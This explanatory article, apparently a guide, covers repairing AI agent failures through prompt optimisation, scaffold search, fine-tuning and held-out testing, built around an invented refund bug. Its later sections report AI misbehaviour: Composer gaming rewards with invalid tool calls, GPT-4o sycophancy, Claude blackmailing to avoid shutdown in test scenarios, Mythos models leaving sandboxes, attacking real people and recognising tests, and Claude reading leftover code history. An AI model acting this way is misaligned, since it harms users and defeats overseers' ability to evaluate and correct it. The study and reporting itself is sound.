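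GEPA picks the prompt to continue from at random among those that lead on at least one request, favouring those that lead on more. This lets it build on prompts with different strengths, since one might be best at handling failed lookups and another at handling customers with several orders. Across four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the system always continued from the best overall prompt.

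On six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. It raised the average for Qwen3 8B, a small model, from 45.2 to 54.9 using about 3,900 runs per task. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, solving mathematics problems or following instructions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that make dozens of tool calls.

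Combining successful prompts can lower performance. A variant of GEPA merged prompts from different branches of the search, which slightly raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average. But on one instruction-following test, Qwen scored 28.2 with merging, 38.6 without it, and 36.9 with the original prompt.

### Keeping a list of lessons

Rewriting the whole prompt at every step can also erase useful advice. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7% accuracy. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

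Their method, ACE, avoids this by storing lessons as separate items in a list. One model attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the traces, and a third turns these into short additions or corrections. Ordinary code then merges them into the list, so adding a lesson about discounts can't delete an old one about failed lookups. Each item also has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful.

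On AppWorld, ACE raised a DeepSeek agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE needed 357 training runs, and GEPA needed 1,434. Even when ACE was trained without the correct answers, the agent scored 57.2%, because it still got feedback on whether its code ran successfully.

That kind of feedback isn't always available. On a task of labelling financial documents, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it learned during the test without the correct answers. The invented refund could cause a similar problem. The $4,815 payment goes through without an error, so a system that took this as success could learn to repeat the mistake.

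GEPA presents short prompts as an advantage, while ACE is meant to build long ones. The better choice probably depends on the task. The ACE paper acknowledges that some question-answering tasks need only brief instructions, whereas an agent that uses many unfamiliar tools can benefit from detailed notes on each.

### Rewriting the whole scaffold

Newer systems also change the tools and control code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and traces of every scaffold tried so far, and lets it write new ones. In the most demanding setting tested, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

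The coding agent proposed better scaffolds when it could read the raw traces. On a text classification task, its median scaffold scored 50.0% with the traces and 34.6% with only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%. A summary may leave out the detail that explains the failure, such as an order number at the end of an error message.

Meta-Harness scored 76.4% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a strong scaffold written by people. The difference is between one and two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the scaffold and to score it.

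Park and colleagues kept their test tasks separate. They compared several systems on GAIA2, using Claude Opus 4.6 and averaging three test runs:

| Scaffold | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2% |
| GEPA | 54.6% |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0% |
| AutoSaddler with a quick diagnosis from one model call | 57.8% |
| AutoSaddler without its list of repair types and schedule | 56.9% |
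| AutoSaddler without its review of each change or a separate set of tasks for choosing changes | 50.6% |

The last row is the most useful for developers. When the system judged its changes only by the tasks it was trying to repair, the agent ended up slightly worse than before. This version fixed about as many old failures as the full system but broke more cases that had worked.

The exact size of AutoSaddler's advantage is less certain because Park and colleagues adapted the rival systems to GAIA2 themselves, and a second, independent run of AutoSaddler reached 58.6%.

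Self-Harness, which groups failures by cause, has the agent's own model propose the changes. It accepts a change only if the score rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. The model sees traces from only one set. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in the other set, GLM-5's score rose from 42.9% to 57.1%, and two other models also improved. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because scores on that set helped decide which changes to keep.

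The three models needed different repairs. MiniMax M2.5 benefited from creating its output files earlier, Qwen3.5 from not repeating failed commands, and GLM-5 from keeping its settings between commands.

A system that rewrites its own scaffold must not be able to change the graders. Otherwise, the invented shop's optimiser could get a perfect score by making the refund test accept $4,815. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping graders and logs in read-only storage.

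### A sensible change at Datadog

In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton gives Datadog's account of a repair that went wrong in Bits Investigation, the company's agent that looks for the causes of failures in computer systems. Its developers added a feature that took the affected service's name from an alert and put it in the agent's starting context.

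This improved the kind of investigation the team had been testing. But it also brought in a lot of irrelevant data, which confused the agent in other investigations. Nothing crashed and no tests failed, so the team noticed only when the agent began missing causes across many internal investigations. Barton doesn't say how large the decline was.

The invented shop could make the same mistake by listing each customer's recent orders and prices at the start of every conversation. The agent would no longer need the unreliable lookup, but it might mix up orders more often when a customer has several.

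Datadog had tested the agent's tools one at a time, which missed cases where each tool returned correct data and the agent combined it wrongly. The company then built a large set of past incidents to replay. At first, each replay contained only data related to the true cause, and the agent did better than in real investigations. Adding data from unrelated services lowered the pass rate by roughly 11%. The first replays would probably also have hidden the harm from the service-name feature, because they contained little irrelevant data for it to bring in.

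Datadog's engineers now test changes on the relevant types of incident and run the full set every week. They later tried a new strategy for reasoning about tools that did very well on a small group of cases, but the full run showed that it made the agent worse overall.

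## Using failures in model training

Suppose the invented shop has tried several prompts, a clearer error message and a new scaffold, and its agent still sometimes asks for a $4,815 refund after a failed lookup. The refund tool's limit blocks the payment. But the tendency to make up a missing amount probably lies in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and only training changes those.

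### Which failures call for training

Training is worth considering when a failure persists across prompts and scaffolds, or appears in many products. The shop's refund rules belong in its prompt and tools, because no other company needs them. Making up a value after a tool fails is a better candidate for training, since an agent that books flights or edits code could make the same mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than training does.

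Most companies that build agents rent their model and can't retrain it, so they can only report the failure to the provider. A useful report includes the shortened test case, the failure rate and the exact model name, but no customer details. The provider may take months to act, or never act, so companies still need their own fixes.

### Corrected traces

*Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model what it should have written and adjusts the weights to make those words more likely. For the invented refund, an example could contain the history up to the lookup error, followed by a handover to a person. *PALADIN* (2025) builds examples this way, cutting each trace at its first tool error and having a teacher model write the recovery. *GeoDisaster* (2026) keeps the situation the same and replaces the wrong action with a correct one that software can check.

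In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) start later, after the whole attempt has failed. They ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on command-line tasks and saved the state of the machine before the grader could change it. A stronger model then continued from that state, told only that the attempt had failed. About 10,000 examples remained after they removed recoveries that failed the grader, broke the task's rules or kept repeating the same steps. Each example keeps the failed attempt as context, but the model is trained only on what the stronger model wrote, so it doesn't learn to imitate the mistake.

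Where a training example starts affects what the model learns. In the refund case, a recovery that starts after the failed attempt would begin with $4,815 already paid out and would teach the agent to report the overpayment, while an example that stops at the lookup error teaches it not to overpay.

One trace is also only one example. *Motif 3* (2026) describes creating more by using an early version of a model to find the decisions that tend to go wrong in failed runs, then generating related cases with corrected actions. For the invented shop, these cases would have different order numbers, prices and error wording.

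Successful traces need checking too. *GeoDisaster* warns that a run can break a rule early and still succeed because a later step makes up for it, and that copying such runs teaches the model to tolerate violations. For example, a run in which an agent overpays, reverses the payment and then refunds the correct $62 would be a bad training example.

*AgentHER* (2026) keeps the failed trace but changes the request to match what the run did achieve, so the trace becomes a correct demonstration. Two model judges have to agree that the new request fits. This could work well for a search that found a true fact other than the one requested. It would be a poor idea for the refund, because the new request would be something like "Pay this customer $4,815", and the model would learn to pay without first finding out the price.

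### Pairs of better and worse actions

*Preference training* uses pairs of actions from the same point, one better than the other. Developers can easily get such pairs by forking the run just after the failed lookup. If 20 of 40 continuations overpay, matching them with the other 20 gives up to 400 pairs, although many will be nearly identical.

A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity for each pair:

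loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂) ] )

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the better and worse actions, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities it gave them before training. β controls how sensitive the method is to changes, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the expression in brackets grows.

Suppose the untrained agent hands over the case 25% of the time and refunds $4,815 half the time. If training changes these to 40% and 5%, the bracket is about 2.8. If it changes them to 20% and 1%, the bracket is about 3.7, so the loss is lower even though the agent hands over the case less often than before training. The remaining 79% could go to retrying the lookup, or to a refund of $48.15. The method compares only these two actions, so the developers still have to run the refund test after training.

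### Failures rebuilt as practice environments

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The refund test is already close to a practice environment, but it still needs a program that generates new order numbers and prices, along with the opposite cases, where the lookup works and the agent must pay the refund.

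GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of +1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If an agent overpays refunds in 1% of ordinary requests, about 85% of groups would contain no wrong refund. Forcing the lookup to fail raises the overpayment rate to 5% and cuts the share of groups with no wrong refund to 44%.

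OpenAI has trained on a failure very similar to the refund bug. Its earlier reasoning models made up information when a tool was unreliable. To address this, OpenAI built environments where tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a browsing test with broken tools, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for the GPT-5 reasoning model. The two models differ in many other ways, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from these environments.

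Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, automate the step from traces to environments:

1. A language model compares successful and failed runs and lists abilities that the agent may lack, such as checking a condition before acting.
2. The system keeps an ability if its absence affects at least 10% of failed runs and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes.
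3. Another model writes a practice environment for each ability, with the same tools as the real task and an automatic grader.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a small add-on to the model for each ability, and a further component learns which add-on to use.

They tested this on τ²-Bench, a set of 164 simulated airline and retail support tasks. For comparison, they gave the prompt-rewriting method GEPA the same list of missing abilities.

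| Method | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own tasks | 37.8% | 53.7% |
| GEPA | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| TRACE | 48.2% | 59.1% |

TRACE leads GEPA by 14 tasks on the first model. Kang and colleagues specify separate training tasks only for their coding experiment. In that experiment, TRACE raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 41%, while GEPA raised it to 31%. The evidence that training can do more than a prompt is therefore stronger for coding than for customer support.

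TRACE's second step could also miss a dangerous behavior. If the invented agent skipped the identity check in 30% of its failures and 28% of its successes, the system would not flag the omission because it barely affects the score.

After supervised training, Xie and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning that includes its latest failures. When an attempt fails, their software saves the state and later has the model try 16 times to recover from that state. The software prioritizes newer failures because an improving model stops making its old mistakes.

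On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model scored 20.2%. Supervised training on recoveries raised the score to 25.8%, ordinary reinforcement learning to 28.0%, and the full method to 34.8%. The full method solved only about six more of the 89 tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning did. If each score comes from a single run, Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.2 for that difference, and about 0.02 for the full method's improvement over the original model. So the training as a whole very probably helped, but the benefit of practising on failures is less certain.

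The model also improved by 6.7 to 12.4 points on three scaffolds it hadn't trained with. However, the trained model recovered from at most 32% of its errors of each type, except for mistakes in using commands.

### Making practice tasks from software bugs

Coding agents need thousands of practice tasks, and real bugs with working tests are scarce. *SWE-smith* (2025) instead adds bugs to working code and has produced more than 50,000 tasks from 128 real repositories. The software's existing tests check each repair, since they fail once the bug is added and should pass again once it is fixed.

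Artificial bugs may differ from the ones programmers make. *BugPilot* (2025) describes how SWE-smith creates bugs by applying rules to alter code, or by having a language model rewrite single functions or undo past changes. BugPilot instead asks an agent to add a feature and keeps the cases where the agent accidentally breaks something else. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes to introduce similar bugs into new code.

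The equivalent for the invented shop would be to break its working tools in realistic ways, such as making the lookup return an empty price, yesterday's price or another customer's order. This would give the agent practice with mistakes that no customer has reported yet, but only if a grader can still determine the correct refund.

### Learning from live users

Practice environments imitate computers better than they imitate people. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model Composer on real use. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs its evaluations to check for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

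In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the amount of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the company doesn't report their uncertainty.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. The training software originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a discarded attempt scores 0, then a valid attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than being discarded. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid calls as bad examples.

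Later, the model avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed that the share of replies with edits was falling, and the company changed the reward.

Live feedback would be a bad way to train the hypothetical refund agent. A customer who receives $4,815 instead of $62 may rate the agent highly, so training on her rating could make the mistake more common.

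### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a problem with a chatbot's conversational behaviour rather than an agent's failed task, but how the incident led to a release check is unusually well documented.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

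The update did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

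*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the restored March version was also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. This is another reason to compare each update with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

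For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because the offline test closely resembles what the model trained on.

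Pressure from users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A year later, OpenAI was still trying to make ChatGPT less flattering, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, includes tests of emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to track the sycophancy score.

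OpenAI also ran a broader check before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company took recent conversations with users' identities removed, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. Because this step-level test uses ordinary traffic, it can estimate how common a problem will be, which a collection of difficult cases can't.

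### Lost skills, exploited graders and slow repairs

Training on one kind of case can make a model worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. If every refund example had a failed lookup and ended in a handover, the model might learn to hand over everything. *PALADIN* therefore included runs without errors as 20% of its 50,000 training traces, and *OffSeeker* (2026) mixed other types of task into its web-search data. *Motif 3* used its early model only to find failures, then trained the final model from an earlier checkpoint on the full mixture of data.

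An update can fix old failures and still make a model worse in other areas. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models. On these, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a roughly 60% lower error rate than GPT-5.5 Instant. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies followed OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no such decline in tests with real users and is investigating the difference. It doesn't say which part of the training caused the decline.

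A model is also far more likely to exploit a flaw in the grader during reinforcement learning than during testing, because it makes thousands of attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose the refund grader accepts a handover only after a failed lookup. The agent could learn to mistype the order number to cause an error and then hand over the case, much as Composer learned to break its tool calls. The grader should accept a handover only if the environment caused the error.

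Training is slow for most teams. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt within a day of recognising the problem, but GPT-5 arrived more than three months later. Cursor's five-hour cycle depends on having a huge number of users and controlling the model, the data and the release. Users usually react to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks.

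A fix made through training is also harder to undo than a change to the prompt. The invented shop can delete one bad sentence from its prompt and keep the rest, but a company that goes back to older weights loses every other improvement trained into the model since then.

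## Overfitting to past incidents

The invented shop now has 20 recorded requests in which the price lookup failed and its agent used the order number as the refund amount. A developer adds a sentence to the system prompt: "If the price lookup returns an error, never use the order number as the refund amount." The agent then passes all 20 cases, but only 12 of 20 *held-out variants*, cases of the same kind of failure that nobody used to make the fix.

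Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the agent were equally good at both sets, all 8 failures would fall among the variants only about once in 600 attempts. Sorting the variants by what they change gives a better one:

| What the variants change | Passed |
|---|---|
| Order number and price | 5 of 5 |
| The customer's wording or language | 4 of 5 |
| The lookup returns a blank price instead of an error | 1 of 5 |
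| The nearby number is a delivery code, not an order number | 2 of 5 |

The new sentence mentions errors and order numbers, and the agent still makes up amounts when either is missing. As a control, the developers run the old agent on the same 20 variants, and it passes 10. The fixed agent passes 12, and a difference of two is hardly evidence that the fix helps outside the recorded cases.

This is *overfitting*, where a system does better on the cases its developers used to build it than on new ones. A passed test can stop being good evidence of reliability in three ways:

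- The fix covers only the recorded case, as here.
- Repeated tuning has fitted the agent to the whole test suite.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

### Fitting the whole suite

An edit to the prompt might fix 5% of the situations customers bring and break another 5%, leaving customers no better off on average. But a suite of 200 tests covers only a small sample of those situations, and it may include more of the fixed situations than the broken ones. About 45% of such edits would raise the suite's score, by an average of about four tests. If the developers keep those edits and discard the rest, the score rises while the agent stays as unreliable as before.

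Rerunning the suite doesn't expose overfitting, because the agent passes the extra tests every time. The damage appears on requests outside the suite, so only new cases can reveal it.

Automatic prompt optimisation makes overfitting worse because it can try hundreds of edits and keep whichever scores best. Park and colleagues' repair system made its agent slightly worse when it had neither a review step nor separate tasks for choosing edits. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a suite of real agent incidents becomes unreliable under repeated tuning, so there is no good rule for how many rounds are safe.

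### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Even without overfitting, a suite of past incidents is a poor guide to failures that haven't happened yet. It also favours new agents over old ones. Suppose an old agent and a new one each fail in 10% of situations, and their failures are unrelated. In a suite made from the old agent's failures, the old agent would fail every test and the new one would pass 90%, although both are equally reliable for customers.

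The *Good–Turing estimate* roughly measures how much a suite is missing. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures seen. If the invented shop has recorded 60 failures, 12 of which are each the only one of their kind, about one in five of its next failures will probably be of a kind it has no test for.

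This assumes that the recorded failures are a fair sample and that the agent keeps failing in the same ways. Complaints aren't a fair sample, and a new model or tool can cause many new failures at once. The answer also depends on how finely developers categorize failures.

### Training on cases like the test

The most detailed evidence on narrow repairs comes from model training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The main test averaged the rate of misbehavior across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

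The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. This only reduced the rate at which the model took that option to 15%.

They then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers in the transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers contained more reasoning about why the assistant should refuse, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

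Direct training almost solved the problem on this test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone during the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios, in situations far from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

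Training on conversations that looked less like the test worked better. In these conversations, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer that fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Three million tokens of this data achieved about the same test result as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the resulting model did better on the wider audit.

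The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than before training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. In another experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

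*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports the related result that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different statements of principles. Kutasov helped supervise that work, so it isn't fully independent support.

These experiments may also involve some overfitting. The researchers compared many datasets on the same dilemmas, so the best dataset's score on them is probably a little too high. The wider audit is more convincing, although Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a limited set of failures and that Claude could still take harmful actions in situations they haven't tested.

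Anthropic hasn't solved the general problem either. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

For the hypothetical refund agent, the equivalent of the advice data might be conversations in which an employee asks whether to guess a missing figure, and the assistant explains why a made-up number is worse than none. Training on these conversations might generalize to delivery dates and addresses better than training on thousands of failed price lookups would. This is untested, because the experiments were about ethical conduct and the refund error is an ordinary mistake.

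### When the model recognises the test

Some agents may do better in a test because they suspect they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests of a model that Anthropic released in November. The tests used a *sandbox*, a closed-off test environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The earlier Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

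The model may really have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3%. If it was one of the recent models that voiced less suspicion, then a model doesn't seem to need to voice much suspicion to have a low rate.

Mythos 5.2 may also just be better at noticing tests. Suppose it recognised 92% of the scenarios as tests and stayed in the sandbox in all of them, but left the sandbox in 39% of the others, the same rate as Mythos 5 overall. Its overall rate would be 0.08 × 39%, or 3.1%, which is the reported figure. There is no evidence that this happened, but the score alone can't rule it out. Both explanations could be partly true.

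Developers can compare trials where a model mentions a test with trials where it doesn't. If misbehaviour is equally rare in both groups, recognition of the test is a less likely explanation for the low rate. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. The descriptions showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This may become more common, as Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

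A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

In the rebuilt version, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

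If a model recognised a test, a failure should still count as a failure, but a pass should count for less than usual. A newer model that does better on the rebuilt incident might have improved, or it might have recognised the scenario. Its training data might even include the investigation, which is now public. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem by testing models whose initial training predated the publication of their test.

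An ordinary support agent probably has less reason to behave differently in a test, but the invented shop's tests contain many clues that they aren't real, such as a customer named "Test User" or a database with only three orders. The developers can replace these with realistic details and compare test results with live ones. If the agent tries to pay a wrong amount after 2% of failed lookups in tests but 15% in real use, the tests are unrepresentative, whether or not the agent recognises them as tests.

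### Writing and protecting held-out cases

For the refund bug, the developers could proceed like this:

1. Describe the mechanism without the details of the incident. Here, the agent needs a value, the tool doesn't provide one, and another number is nearby.
2. Write about 40 variants that keep the mechanism but change the surface, such as the order number, the currency, the customer's language or the wording of the error.
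3. Run the old agent several times on each variant, and drop any that never produce the failure.
4. Before anybody starts on the fix, put half of the variants in a development set and hold out the rest.
5. Use only the original incident and the development set to write and tune the fix.
6. Run the finished fix and the old agent on the held-out variants, and compare them.
7. If a held-out failure leads to another change, move that case to the development set and write a new one to replace it.

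The last step is easy to neglect. The invented shop's developers learned that blank prices are a problem by sorting the 8 failures into a table. They should use that knowledge, but the same 20 variants can no longer show whether the next fix works on new cases.

A random split can also put near-copies in both the development and held-out sets. If both sets contain blank prices, a good held-out score shows that the agent can handle other blank prices, but not that it can handle a new kind of missing value. The held-out set should therefore include some kinds of changes that the development set doesn't.

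Test variants can differ from the original cases a little or a lot. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a program that learns to recognise forks. The same forks seen from new angles are an easy test, and a new fork of similar design is only a little harder. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a transparent table, is much harder.

For the refund agent, a test with a new order number is very close to the original incident. A test with a blank price is further away, and one where the parcel-tracking tool fails and the agent may make up a delivery date is further still. The developers should include some cases at each distance and report the results separately. A fix that works for every missing price but not for missing dates is still useful, as long as nobody claims that it stops the agent from making up values in general.

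Surface details can affect a model's behavior more than developers expect. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Developers should never test on a case they used in training. Cases can reach the model through corrected traces, practice environments, examples in a prompt or an automatically written list of lessons, so developers need to record where each case has been used. The agent may also find the answers itself. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier trials. Developers should therefore keep held-out cases and their results where the agent can't read them.

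Recent use is a particularly good source of new cases because an incident that happened after a repair can't have influenced that repair. Each month, the invented shop could grade 100 randomly chosen recent requests, including ones that nobody complained about. These may be easier or harder than last month's, so the developers should also run the previous version of the agent on them. They can then add the failures to the development set and remove obsolete tests from the suite.

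Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization," so the held-out set also needs opposite cases, such as 20 ordinary refunds that the agent should issue on its own.

### Why a narrow test can still be worth keeping

A developer at the invented shop might object that a test for the $4,815 refund doesn't need to generalise, because the shop has already lost that money and would be foolish to lose it again in exactly the same way.

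I think this is right. By the shop's own invented estimates, a change has about a 6% chance of breaking the refund test, and the resulting mistake would cost about $5,000, so an $8 test guards against an expected loss of about $300. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault such as a specific jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. They objected to doing this with the ethical dilemmas because those failures were a symptom of a much broader problem.

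So developers can use the narrow test to guard against a known mistake. If the test starts failing, the mistake has probably come back and they should stop the release, but a pass means only that this mistake hasn't returned.

Teams run into trouble when they treat the guard's pass rate as a measure of quality. Suppose an agent passes 99% of 200 guard tests but handles only 91 of 100 recent requests correctly. Pooling all 300 results gives a score of 96.3%. Adding another 100 guard tests with the same pass rate would raise the score to 97%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

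Keeping two separate suites avoids this. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, regularly runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions. The invented shop could report the guard suite as a list of known mistakes that have come back, and the quality suite as the share of recent requests the agent handled correctly.

A quality suite can also become less useful over time, and if its tasks are too simple, it may not show improvements even before the agent passes everything. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's coding tests allowed only one attempt at a reply and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of tests for agents.

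A regression test can be too narrow. If the refund test always used order 4815, an agent whose prompt said to hand that order to a person could pass and still overpay the customer with order 4816. Using a new order number and price in each trial prevents this and adds almost nothing to the cost.
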